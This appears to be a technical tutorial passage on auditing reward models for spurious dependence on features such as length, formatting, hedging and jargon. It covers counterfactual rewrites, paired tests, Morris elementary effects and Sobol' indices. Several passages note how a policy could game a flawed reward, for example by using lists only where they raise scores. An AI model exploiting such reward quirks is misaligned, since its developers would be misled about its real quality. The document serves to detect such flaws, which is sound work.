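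A second test treated a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length, which should be about zero. The team resampled roughly 9,000 film reviews so that the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell to zero among negative ones. The naive estimate followed this correlation closely. The estimates from both rewriting methods stayed near zero, though the single-rewrite estimate drifted downwards. In a third test, on 5,148 answers, the team made helpful answers increasingly likely to be complex. The naive estimate of the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's reward grew with the correlation, while RATE's estimate changed much less. This test shows that RATE's estimate is more stable, but it can't show whether the estimate is accurate because the true effect is unknown.

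These results are strong evidence against the naive method. The evidence for using a second rewrite comes mostly from the typo experiment, where the rewriter makes the same correction in both directions, as the theory requires. None of the tests used a rewriter whose errors clearly depend on direction.

On three real reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that the "length bias" found in earlier evaluations may be mainly an artefact of comparing different answers. The developers of one of the three models had tried to remove the length bias of FsfairX, and they reduced it less by RATE's estimate than by the naive one.

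*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double rewrite on four reward models and five features, with 100 questions per feature. It also collected three human judgements of which version was better for each pair. These help with off-target changes, because people should also prefer a rewrite that accidentally improves an answer. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for list formatting. Some rewrites changed more than the chosen feature. In one illustration of added length, a ten-word sentence about exercise also gained new information, the detail of jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day.

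### Building every combination of several features

RATE changes one yes-or-no feature at a time. To find out whether the effect of one feature depends on another, the auditor needs a factorial set, which contains every combination of feature values for the same prompt. Three features with two values each give 2³ = 8 texts per prompt, and ten give 1,024. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) built such a set by combining three headers, three sets of instructions, three footers and two layouts into 54 versions of each prompt, and tested only three models on them to limit computation.

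Writing the texts is fairly cheap. Reber and colleagues paid about $60 for 50,000 rewrites of film reviews, so 1,024 versions of an answer to each of 500 prompts would cost around $600 at that rate. Making sure that only the chosen feature changes takes more work.

Suppose the prompt asks how to get a coffee stain out of a cotton shirt, and the features are length (80 or 160 words), format (prose or numbered list) and hedging (present or absent). The auditor could proceed as follows:

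1. Write down the steps and warnings that every version must contain.
2. Have a language model write an 80-word and a 160-word answer from those notes.
3. Have it rewrite each answer twice, once as a list and once as prose, even if the answer is already prose.
4. Add a fixed hedging sentence to a copy of each of the four texts.

Rewriting prose as prose follows the logic of RATE, because it sends every text through the rewriter equally often. The hedge is added last because a later rewrite might remove it. It also adds a few words, so the auditor should either trim the text elsewhere or define length without counting the hedge. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) took a similar precaution when changing the person's gender in some biographies of attorneys and paralegals, editing the same number for each occupation.

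Some combinations of feature values are impossible, such as many exclamation marks in a three-word answer. A rewriter told to be very brief and to explain every step in detail will either drop details or exceed the length limit, so the text will be mislabeled in the dataset. One remedy is to choose less extreme values, such as 80 words instead of 20. Another is to redefine a feature so that it can vary independently of the others, for example by replacing total length with the number of words per step.

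The auditor can also leave out the impossible combination, but then the features are no longer independent. If there are two features and the three remaining combinations are equally common, the correlation between being short and being detailed is −0.5. The data also don't show how the reward model would score the missing combination.

### Checking the texts

A language model told to write 80 words may write more or fewer, so the auditor should measure every feature in the finished texts. A program can count words and list items. A second language model can label the tone of each text without seeing the instruction that produced it. For each feature, the auditor should then check whether the other features differ between the texts with one value and the texts with the other. If the list versions average 150 words and the prose versions 120, and the reward rises by 0.01 per word, then 0.3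 points of the apparent effect of lists are due to length.

*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) runs automatic checks on the rewrites it uses to test language models as judges. Each rewrite must keep all numbers, contain as many negations as the original, add no new web addresses, and share enough content words with the original. The limits on word overlap and length depend on the feature being changed. A rewrite that adds hedging must have a word overlap of at least 0.70, measured as the words in both texts divided by the words in either, and a length between 0.95 and 1.40 times the original. A rewrite for brevity needs an overlap of only 0.55 and a length between 0.55 and 0.92 times the original. On a dataset of research papers, rewrites by the language model failed the checks on numbers, so Shin and Sala used only rule-based edits there.

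A text can pass such checks even though its meaning has changed, as Shin and Sala acknowledge. In one restaurant review that passed, the customer originally loved the patio and bar area, but in the shorter version only found them nice. If a judge is scoring how positive the review is, the rewrite has changed what the judge should measure. Human raters can catch such changes. Xu and colleagues had people score their prose rewrites, and the ratings confirmed that quality had not changed.

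In the biography study, Claude Opus made the edits and could mark any as infeasible. Claude Sonnet judged each result, given only the two texts and the target, and Opus had one chance to correct a failure. The edits then went through five automatic checks, one of which required a word count between 0.75 and 1.30 times the original. The team discarded any edit that still failed.

Discarding texts biases the sample toward those that were easy to edit. The strict filter in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* rejected most of the generated paraphrases. If short, simple answers pass a filter more often than long ones, the audit's results will mainly describe short, simple answers. The auditor should report how many texts each filter removed and how they differed from the rest. If one version of an answer is discarded, the auditor should discard the others too, so that the combinations stay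 balanced.

The auditor can sometimes correct small imbalances by weighting the texts. *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments* (2026) demonstrates this for a hypothetical experiment on profanity, in which a language model writes a clean counterpart to each profane comment. The method finds weights that make the measured features match exactly between the two groups while changing the original distribution as little as possible, but it cannot balance unmeasured features.

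Reward models also have some numerical noise, which limits how small an effect an audit can detect. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* reports that rescoring identical texts in batches of a different size changed between 2% and 20% of the pronoun decisions, depending on the reward model.

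## Changing one feature at a time

The simplest test is to score two versions of an answer that differ only in the chosen feature and subtract one score from the other. The paired test averages this difference over many answers, and most of the audits described so far use some form of it. The average can miss a feature that raises the scores of some answers and lowers those of others, but auditors can fix this by also reporting how much the differences vary.

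### The paired test

Suppose an auditor has m prompts, each with several answers, and wants to know how hedging affects the reward.

1. For each answer, make one version with the feature and one without it, using a rule, a template or the double rewrite of RATE.
2. Score both versions against the same prompt. Subtract the reward of the version without the feature from the reward of the version with it.
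3. Average these differences within each prompt to get Dᵢ for prompt i, then average the Dᵢ over all prompts to get the effect D.
4. Divide the standard deviation of the Dᵢ by √m to get the standard error, and report D ± 1.96 standard errors as a 95% interval.

The last step clusters the data by prompt, treating prompts rather than answers as the independent observations. Answers to the same prompt share a topic and often much of their content, so an edit tends to affect them similarly. Suppose there are 200 prompts with four answers each. The 800 differences average 0.30 points with a standard deviation of 1, and differences from the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5. An auditor who treats all 800 as independent gets an interval of 0.23 to 0.37. Clustering widens it to 0.19 to 0.41. If the auditor can collect more data, it is therefore usually better to add new prompts than more answers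 to the old ones.

Pairing makes the estimate much more precise because whatever makes one answer better than another is present in both versions and cancels out. If rewards have a standard deviation of 3 across answers, comparing 800 hedged answers with 800 unrelated answers gives a margin of error of about 0.29 points, nearly as large as the effect itself, even when all the answers are independent.

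Testing ten features also takes only 10 rewrites per answer, or 20 with RATE, while a full factorial set needs 1,024 versions. The result has a sign and is measured in reward points, so a developer can compare it with the typical gap between good and bad answers. It is also easy to interpret, because if only one thing changed, that thing must have caused the difference. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) gives this ease of interpretation as one reason modellers keep using one-at-a-time tests despite their weaknesses.

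### Paired tests on real reward models

Published audits often report a summary other than the average difference, which changes what the result means. For the double rewrites described in the previous section, Bharadwaj and colleagues report the skew rate, which is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the version with more of the feature. They compare it with the share of pairs in which most human raters prefer that version.

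The four reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The reward models therefore had no overall preference for jargon, whereas people tended to reject it. If the models' choices were independent of the human ones, these two rates would produce disagreement in about 49% of pairs. The actual rate, noted earlier, was above 50%, so the reward models were no better than chance at predicting where people would accept jargon.

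Reward models and people can also favor a feature at similar rates yet disagree on individual pairs. The reward models preferred the more flattering version slightly less often than people did, but they contradicted the majority of raters on 40.6% of those pairs. Part of the mismatch arises because the raters often disagreed with each other about flattery.

Like the win rates discussed earlier, a skew rate does not measure the size of the differences. One hundred pairs is also a small sample. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained the reward models on examples that penalise length, the skew towards longer answers fell by 15.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 29.7.

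Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, ran a much broader audit of 26 reward models, including language models prompted to act as judges. For pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, they measured the confidence σ(r(x, better) − r(x, worse)), the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the correct choice. They then applied ten kinds of change, five to the prompt, such as adding typos or an irrelevant web link, and five to the answers, such as lengthening them, replacing words with synonyms or translating them.

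For each change, they subtracted the new confidence from the original and divided the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops, which gives a form of Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size. To test whether the drop could be due to chance, they randomly flipped the signs of the individual drops many times and counted how often the result was at least as extreme as the real one. This test doesn't assume that the drops are normally distributed, and often they were not. An auditor with several pairs per prompt should flip all the signs for a prompt together, for the same reason that the interval above is clustered.

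On the chat questions of RM-Bench, another test set for reward models, translation significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 models, synonyms did so for 20, and lengthening the answers did so for only four. Zang and colleagues conclude that the models may rely more on surface wording than on meaning. That is plausible, but a clumsy synonym or translation can also obscure a real difference between two answers, in which case some loss of confidence would be reasonable.

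The test flags only drops in confidence. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, lengthening the answers raised confidence (an effect of −0.38), as did adding Markdown structure (−0.49). Both effects are larger in magnitude than most of the drops that the test flagged, but neither counts as a problem. For an auditor checking whether the reward depends on length, a rise matters as much as a drop, so the test should be two-sided.

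Changes in confidence also do not show how many points the gap between two answers has changed by. If the gap falls from 6 points to 4, confidence falls from 0.998 to 0.982, but the same 2-point fall from 1 to −1 lowers confidence from 0.73 to 0.27. Like the ranking test of Wu and colleagues, confidence does not detect any bonus that a change adds to both answers. *Reward Auditor* therefore measures how well a reward model still tells good answers from bad ones after a change, but provides little information about what a policy could gain by making that change.

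Zang and colleagues also tested whether the audit predicts training results. They chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and trained two policies with each, one normally and one with the same kinds of changes added to prompts and answers. A language model judged the two policies against each other. The higher a reward model's risk, the worse its second policy did, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The change in the reward model's accuracy was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of −0.26 that was not statistically significant. The result supports measuring the size of a shift as well as counting reversed rankings. But ten reward models is a small sample, and choosing them from the two ends of the scale tends to produce a higher correlation than choosing them at random would.

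*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2025) examines one choice between two answers at a time. A language model picks out the words that bear on one of 15 attributes, such as correctness, assertiveness or verbosity. It then rewrites the preferred answer to be worse in that respect, or the rejected answer to be better. A rewrite that flips the reward model's preference is called a counterfactual, and one that leaves it unchanged is called a semifactual.

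Jiang and colleagues define a reward model's "global sensitivity" to an attribute as the share of comparisons that flip. They computed it for three small reward models, starting from 500 comparisons in each of three datasets and keeping those on which all three models agreed. One of the models had been trained on the dataset about harmful requests. When the team made preferred answers in that dataset worse, this model was most sensitive to harmlessness and three related attributes. The ranking of attributes by its sensitivity correlated at only 0.10 to 0.16 with the rankings for the other two models, which correlated at 0.68 with each other. The method therefore detected a known difference in training, which is good evidence that it measures something real.

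This "global" figure is an average of many local tests, not a share of the reward's variance. Like any count of overturned rankings, it also depends on how close the original scores were. Suppose a rewrite always lowers the reward by 1 point. It flips 80% of comparisons in a dataset where 80% of the gaps are below 1 point, and 10% in a dataset where 10% are. The sensitivity appears to differ by a factor of eight, although the reward model responds identically in both.

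### The objection to a single baseline

In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), Saltelli and Annoni gave a geometric argument against the engineers' practice of changing one input at a time from a single reference point. Picture three inputs as the three dimensions of a cube with sides of length 1, and start at the centre. Moving one input at a time to its highest or lowest value leads to the middle of a face and never to a corner. All of these points lie on or inside a ball that just touches the faces. With d inputs, the ball fills this share of the cube:

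π^(d/2) / (2^d · Γ(d/2 + 1))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The share is 52% for three inputs and 0.25% for ten. These figures overstate the test's coverage, since it samples only a few points in the ball. In ten dimensions, each corner is more than three times as far from the centre as any point the test samples.

For features that are either present or absent, every possible text is a corner, so counting corners makes more sense than measuring volume. Starting from one text and changing each feature separately covers 4 of the 8 combinations of three features, but only 11 of the 1,024 combinations of ten.

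Low coverage is not a problem if the effects are additive, but a test from one baseline cannot show whether they are. If a hedge lowers the score by 2 points in a short answer but does not change it in a long one, an auditor who starts from a short answer will report a 2-point effect and have no reason to doubt it.

The objection to using a single baseline is weaker for audits of reward models, because they edit hundreds of answers that already differ in length, tone, formatting and quality. Each feature is therefore changed from many starting points. Saltelli and colleagues themselves classify a method as global if it measures the effects of small changes at many points in the input space, even if it changes one input at a time.

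This reply is stronger when the original answers are more varied. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o write all their original answers, with the same short instruction to be as helpful as possible. Those answers probably resemble each other in tone and structure more than answers from several models would. If none of them is curt or badly organised, the audit doesn't measure how jargon affects the reward model's scores for such answers. Auditors can check for such gaps by counting how often each combination of features occurs among the original answers.

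### An effect that averages to zero

Even with varied starting points, an average can hide an effect. The following toy reward shows how:

R = q + 0.5L + 0.5fs

Here q is quality (+1 for a good answer, −1 for a bad one), L is length (+1 long, −1 short), f is formatting (+1 a list, −1 prose) and s is tone (+1 confident, −1 hedged). Each feature takes either value with probability one half, independently of the others. The reward should depend only on quality, so the other three features are spurious.

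Making an answer longer moves L from −1 to +1 and always adds 1 point. Turning prose into a list has an effect that depends on the tone:

| Tone | Value of 0.5fs in prose | Value of 0.5fs in a list | Effect of switching to a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (s = +1) | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Hedged (s = −1) | +0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

Suppose an auditor runs the paired test for lists on one answer to each of 400 prompts, half of them confident. Switching to a list changes every score by a full point, but the average difference is zero, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to +0.1. The auditor would therefore conclude with some assurance that the reward model ignores lists. A policy trained on this reward could gain a point by using lists in confident answers and prose in hedged ones.

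The average also depends on the mix of answers. It is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 if 70% of them are confident and 1 if all of them are. Two careful auditors could disagree about the same reward model because one sampled from a more confident policy.

A skew rate has the same weakness. For lists in the toy reward, it would be 50%, the same as for a feature that only adds random noise. The 47.5% that Bharadwaj and colleagues found for jargon could mean either that jargon hardly affects the reward or that it raises the reward for some answers and lowers it for others.

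### Elementary effects

The statistician Max Morris proposed a way to catch such cases in his 1991 paper *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments*. His method still changes one input at a time, but it starts from many random points and records both the average of each input's effects and how much they vary. Morris designed it as a first screening to find which inputs matter in computer simulations that have many.

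The elementary effect of input i at a point X is the change in the output after a step of size Δ in that input, divided by Δ:

EEᵢ = [R(X₁, …, Xᵢ + Δ, …, X_d) − R(X₁, …, X_d)] / Δ

The simplest way to handle a feature with two values is to count the whole switch from −1 to +1 as one step. The elementary effect is then the reward at +1 minus the reward at −1, with everything else fixed.

Morris saved runs by linking the steps into trajectories. A trajectory starts at a random point and changes each input once, in random order, keeping every change. Each point between the first and last is therefore used twice, as the end of one step and the start of the next. A trajectory through d inputs needs d + 1 runs and gives one elementary effect for each input, so r trajectories need r(d + 1) runs, compared with 2rd if every effect had its own pair of runs.

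Here is one trajectory for the toy reward. It starts from a good, short, confident answer in prose.

| Change | q | L | f | s | Reward | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | |
| Prose to list | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 | f: +1 |
| Short to long | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 2 | L: +1 |
| Confident to hedged | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 1 | s: +1 |
| Good to bad | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | q: +2 |

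In the last two rows, the reward falls because the feature moves from +1 to −1, so the elementary effect is positive. Now suppose a second trajectory starts from a good, long, hedged list, and the first change turns it into prose, raising the reward from 1 to 2. The list scored one point lower than the prose, so this time the elementary effect of f is −1.

After running all the trajectories, the auditor calculates the mean of each feature's elementary effects, the mean of their absolute values, and their standard deviation. Morris used the mean and the standard deviation. Later researchers added the mean absolute value because positive and negative effects can cancel in the ordinary mean and make an important input look unimportant (Bolado-Lavin and Costescu Badea, 2008, *Review of Sensitivity Analysis Methods and Experience for Geological Disposal*). For the toy reward, the figures over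 many trajectories are as follows.

| Feature | Mean | Mean absolute value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (q) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Length (L) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Formatting (f) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tone (s) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Length and formatting have the same mean absolute value, because switching either one changes the reward by 1 point. They differ in the other two columns because length always moves the reward in the same direction, while the effect of formatting changes sign. A feature's effect can also vary without changing sign. If the reward contained 0.5f + 0.25fs instead of 0.5fs, a list would add 1.5 points to a confident answer and 0.5 to a hedged one. The mean and the mean absolute value would both be 1, and the standard deviation would be 0.5.

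In a simulation with continuous inputs, a large standard deviation can mean that the input interacts with another or that its own effect is nonlinear, and the method does not distinguish the two. A feature with only two values cannot have a nonlinear effect of its own, so if the edits are clean, any variation in its effect must come from other features. The standard deviation still does not show which ones. Formatting and tone have similar figures in the table, but they could also have similar figures if each interacted with some third feature rather than with each other.

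*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) applies the method to a simple model of a river and the dyke beside it. With eight inputs and five trajectories, this took 45 runs. Three inputs, including the river's width, had no visible effect on either the flood level or the cost of the dyke, so Iooss and Lemaître fixed them for the rest of the analysis. For the flood level, the standard deviations of the effects were small, which means that the inputs' effects nearly add up. For the cost, four inputs had standard deviations about as large as their mean absolute effects, a sign of nonlinear effects or interactions.

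Bolado-Lavin and Costescu Badea show a harder case, an artificial function with 20 inputs that Morris designed as a test. Four trajectories, or 84 runs, were enough to sort the inputs into ten with negligible effects, three with steady effects and seven with curved or interacting ones, which matches how Morris built the function. Trying every combination of two values per input would have taken more than a million runs.

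### Using the method on texts

Iooss and Lemaître cite a recommendation of 4 to 10 trajectories, which suits simulations that take hours to run. Using so few is risky for features like those in the toy reward. Each elementary effect of f is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the chance that all r of them have the same sign is 2^(1 − r), which is one in eight for four trajectories and about 0.2% for ten. When this happens, formatting looks exactly like a feature with a steady effect. Scoring a text takes little compute, so an auditor can easily run hundreds of trajectories.

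In a trajectory, a text that has been rewritten ten times carries the accumulated errors of all ten rewrites, so the last features are tested on the most distorted versions. Changing each feature separately from the original answer is safer. This requires the same d + 1 texts per starting answer, and no text goes through more than one edit, or two with RATE. An auditor who has run the paired test for every feature on the same set of answers already has these data and only needs to report the mean absolute value and the standard deviation next to the mean. Morris's design samples all regions of the input space evenly, while an audit gives more weight to the kinds of answers that are common in its distribution.

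Noise is a harder problem. The simulations Morris had in mind return the same output whenever the inputs are the same, so a standard deviation above zero has to come from the model. Two rewrites of an answer usually differ in small, unintended ways that also change the reward. Suppose a feature has no effect, but these accidental changes shift the difference in reward by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5. The mean difference will be close to zero, as it should be, but the mean absolute difference will be about 0.4 and the standard deviation 0.5, which an auditor could mistake for an effect that changes sign.

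A control edit helps tell the two apart. The auditor has the language model rewrite each answer twice without changing the feature, for example from prose to prose, and calculates the same figures from the differences between the two rewrites. If the standard deviation is 0.5 points for the control and 1.1 for the real edit, noise explains only part of the variation. Variances of independent sources add, so the part due to the feature is about √(1.1² − 0.5²) ≈ 0.98 points. This calculation assumes that the real edit is no noisier than the control, but turning prose into a list usually disturbs a text more than rephrasing it does, so the auditor should treat 0.98 as an upper estimate.

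## Dividing the variance of the reward among features

In the toy reward R = q + 0.5L + 0.5fs (quality, length, formatting and tone, each +1 or −1), elementary effects show that the effect of adding a list varies from one answer to the next, but not that tone is the reason. The Hoeffding–Sobol' decomposition can identify tone as the reason because it divides the variance of the reward into one part for each feature and one for each combination of features, including formatting and tone together. Each part's share of the total variance is called a Sobol' index. The version used here requires features that vary independently, which auditors can arrange when they write the texts themselves.

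### Splitting the reward into components

Treat the reward as a function of d independent features X₁, …, X_d. Its components are built from averages:

g₀ = E[R]

gᵢ(Xᵢ) = E[R | Xᵢ] − g₀

gᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = E[R | Xᵢ, Xⱼ] − gᵢ(Xᵢ) − gⱼ(Xⱼ) − g₀

The constant g₀ is the average reward. The component gᵢ is how much the expected reward changes when the auditor knows feature i, and gᵢⱼ is the additional change from knowing features i and j together, beyond the sum of their separate effects. Components for three or more features follow the same pattern. The last component, which involves all d features, is the remainder, so the components add up to exactly R.

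Each component averages to zero over any one of its own features, whatever values the others have. For example, when we average gᵢⱼ over Xⱼ, the term E[R | Xᵢ, Xⱼ] becomes E[R | Xᵢ] because the features are independent, and E[R | Xᵢ] equals gᵢ + g₀. The term gⱼ averages to zero, so the average of gᵢⱼ is gᵢ + g₀ − gᵢ − g₀ = 0.

It follows that any two different components are uncorrelated. At least one of them must contain a feature that the other lacks. Hold everything else fixed and average their product over that feature. The component without the feature stays constant, and the one with it averages to zero, so the product does too. The variance of a sum of uncorrelated terms is the sum of their variances, which gives

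Var(R) = Σ Vᵢ + Σ Vᵢⱼ + … + V₁₂…d

where Vᵢ is the variance of gᵢ, Vᵢⱼ the variance of gᵢⱼ, and so on. There are 2^d − 1 parts, or 15 for four features. Costa, Gadat and colleagues (2026), in *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis*, give a general formula for them. For a pair, it reduces to Vᵢⱼ = Var(E[R | Xᵢ, Xⱼ]) − Vᵢ − Vⱼ.

Dividing by Var(R) turns these variances into indices:

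- The first-order index Sᵢ = Vᵢ / Var(R) is the share explained by knowing feature i alone.
- The interaction index Sᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ / Var(R) is the share that belongs to the pair.
- The total index S_Tᵢ = E[Var(R | all features except Xᵢ)] / Var(R) is the share that remains when the auditor knows everything except feature i.

Knowing all the other features removes every component of the variance that does not involve feature i. The total index is therefore the sum of the feature's first-order index and the indices of all interactions that involve it. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) recommends the total index as a one-number summary of a feature's contribution. First-order indices add up to at most 1, while total indices add up to at least 1 because the variance due to an interaction between two features counts towards both.

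### The decomposition of the toy reward

Each feature in the toy reward takes either of its two values with probability one half. The term q contributes 1 to the variance of the reward, and 0.5L and 0.5fs contribute 0.25 each, for a total of 1.5.

Knowing the formatting f alone does not help to predict the reward. For both lists and prose, the contributions of quality, length and tone average to zero, and so does the product 0.5fs. The first-order index of f is therefore zero, as is that of s. Given both features, the expected reward is E[R | f, s] = 0.5fs, which is +0.5 or −0.5 equally often and has a variance of 0.25. Dividing this by the total variance of 1.5 gives an interaction index of 0.167 for the pair.

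To find the total index of f, suppose the auditor knows q, L and s. The reward can still be 0.5 higher or lower depending on the formatting, so a variance of 0.25 remains, and the index is again 0.167.

| Feature | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (q) | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Length (L) | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Formatting (f) | 0 | 0.167 |
| Tone (s) | 0 | 0.167 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.833, and the remaining 0.167 comes from the interaction. An auditor who computed only these indices, or only the average of a paired test, would conclude that the reward model ignores lists.

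For features with two values, the two methods are closely related. If a feature occurs in a fraction p of texts, independently of the others, then

Vᵢ = p(1 − p) · (mean elementary effect)²

V_Tᵢ = p(1 − p) · (mean² + standard deviation²)

where V_Tᵢ is the total index before division by Var(R). Formatting has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which gives 0 and 0.25. An auditor who already has elementary effects from texts that follow the audit distribution can therefore calculate both indices without writing anything new. The further information in a full decomposition is which features interact.

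The first-order index also depends on how common the other feature's values are. If 70% of the answers are confident, a list adds 0.4 points on average, and the first-order index of formatting rises from 0 to 0.027. The interaction index falls from 0.167 to 0.14, and the total index of formatting stays at 0.167. The total index is the better test of whether a reward model ignores a feature, because it is zero only if the feature never changes the reward on the audit distribution.

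### Exact shares from every combination

With four two-valued features, the auditor can write responses covering all 16 combinations for each prompt and calculate the indices directly. Quality also needs two versions, such as a correct answer and the same answer with a planted factual error.

The auditor can code each feature as +1 or −1. To find the coefficient for a set of features, the auditor multiplies each text's reward by that text's codes for the features in the set, then averages the products over the 16 texts. The square of the coefficient is the variance that belongs to the set. For formatting and tone, the coefficient is the sum of the rewards of the eight texts in which f and s have the same sign, minus the sum for the other eight, divided by 16. In the toy reward, this is 0.5, and its square is 0.25, as before. Repeating the calculation for each of the 15 possible sets gives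 the whole decomposition. This method assumes that each value is equally common. For other frequencies, the auditor uses the definitions above and weights each text in the averages by how often its combination of values occurs.

The shares add up to 100% because the set is balanced. If an auditor discards one of the 16 texts, the shares overlap. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) uses a balanced design to study how the rating scale affects the scores that language models give to texts. It crosses 40 changes of scale with three tasks, two prompting strategies and five models, and each of the 1,200 combinations occurs exactly once.

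Variation between prompts can hide the effects of features when an audit uses raw rewards, so the prompt needs to be treated separately. The same problem arises in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), which compares 12 forecasting methods on 400 questions. Some questions are easier than others, and differences between questions account for 62.2% of the variance in scores. Differences between methods account for only 2.7%, although they are far too large to be due to chance. Once the variance between questions is removed, the methods account for about 7% of the rest.

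The solution is to treat the prompt as a block. The auditor computes the 15 coefficients separately for each prompt, squares them, averages the squares over all prompts, and divides by the average variance within a prompt. The squaring comes before the averaging so that coefficients with opposite signs don't cancel. Suppose that switching from prose to a list adds 1 point for half of the prompts and subtracts 1 point for the other half. The coefficients are +0.5 and −0.5, so their squares average 0.25, but averaging the coefficients first would give zero. The difference between the two results is the interaction between the feature and the prompt, which is worth reporting because a policy can learn to use lists only for prompts where they raise the reward.

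### Random sampling with swapped columns

Ten features would require 1,024 texts per prompt. Random sampling needs far fewer:

1. For each of N prompts, draw two independent sets of feature values. The first sets form the rows of a matrix A and the second sets the rows of a matrix B. Each matrix has one column per feature.
2. For each feature i, copy A and replace column i with column i of B. Call the result Aᵢ.
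3. Write and score a text for every row of A, B and the d mixed matrices. This takes N(d + 2) texts.
4. Subtract from each reward the prompt's average reward, estimated from separate answers.

Two formulas, named after Andrea Saltelli and Michiel Jansen, then estimate the variances behind the first-order and total indices:

Saltelli: Vᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σ R(B) · [R(Aᵢ) − R(A)]

Jansen: V_Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σ [R(A) − R(Aᵢ)]²

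The sums run over the N rows. Half the average squared difference between R(A) and R(B) estimates the variance within prompts, which is the denominator of both indices.

The Saltelli formula works because corresponding rows of B and Aᵢ share only feature i, so if their rewards tend to be high together, feature i must be the reason. Costa and colleagues call this the "pick-freeze" trick and show that the covariance of the two rewards equals Var(E[R | Xᵢ]). Rows of A and B share no features, so subtracting R(A) changes nothing on average but reduces the noise. In the Jansen formula, the two rows differ only in feature i. Half the average squared difference between two independent draws equals their variance, so the formula gives the variance that feature i causes while the others stay fixed.

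Here is one row for formatting in the toy reward:

| Text | q | L | f | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| B | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| A with B's formatting | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

This row contributes 2 · (0 − 1) = −2 to the Saltelli sum. Other rows contribute positive amounts. Over many rows, the average approaches zero, which is the correct value. The same row contributes (1 − 0)²/2 = 0.5 to the Jansen average. In half of all rows, A and B have the same formatting and the contribution is zero, so the average approaches 0.25, which is also correct.

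With ten features and 500 prompts, sampling takes 6,000 texts, compared with 512,000 for the full set. It gives the first-order and total indices, but not the individual interactions. To measure the interaction between one pair of features, the auditor makes another mixed matrix in which both columns come from B, which takes N more texts. Doing this for every possible combination takes about 2^d · N texts, as the full set does. With only four features, sampling takes 3,000 texts and the full set takes 8,000. Rewriting that many texts takes little enough effort that the full set is usually worth it.

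### How the estimates go wrong

An estimate of a variance can be negative even though the variance itself cannot. In *Learning to Choose*, Loachamin-Suntaxi, Lazar and colleagues (2026) built a team of language-model agents that select and run sensitivity analyses. They tested it on a standard function with 15 inputs, whose influence falls steadily from the first to the last. With N = 25,000, the estimated first-order and total indices of inputs 8 to 15 were negative in all three sessions. The true first-order indices of these inputs are about 0.005 or less, so small random errors were enough to make the estimates negative. The negative total indices must have come from a formula other than Jansen's, which averages squares and so cannot give a negative result.

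An audit of texts will usually have a much smaller N. For formatting in the toy reward, the Saltelli estimate of the first-order index has a standard error of 0.026 when N is 500. The true index is zero, so about half of all audits would report a negative number. The standard error is larger if the auditor doesn't subtract prompt averages, rising to 0.068 when the variance between prompts is 9. The Jansen estimate of the total index is more precise, with a standard error of about 0.008, because it uses only differences in reward between texts that share every feature except formatting.

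Auditors should report negative estimates unchanged, with an interval, because replacing them with zero makes weak features look stronger on average. Costa and colleagues propose an algorithm that estimates all the indices together, constraining them to be non-negative and sum to 1. On simulated functions, its estimates varied less than separate pick-freeze estimates from a comparable number of evaluations. However, an estimate that cannot fall below zero will usually be slightly positive even for a feature with no effect, so a positive value is not evidence of dependence.

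The Jansen formula is instead sensitive to random noise, which adds to the squared differences. In the previous section, the difference in reward between two rewrites of the same answer had a standard deviation of 0.5, for reasons unrelated to any feature. This noise adds 0.5²/2 = 0.125 to every V_Tᵢ and to the overall variance. A feature with no effect would then get a total index of 0.125/1.625 = 0.08, and formatting would get 0.23 instead of 0.17. More prompts would not remove this bias, because squared errors do not cancel. The auditor can measure the noise with control edits and subtract its contribution.

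Squaring the coefficients from a full set of combinations causes the same problem. One remedy is to write two independent sets of 16 texts and multiply each coefficient from the first set by the corresponding coefficient from the second. If the errors in the two sets are independent, they average out.

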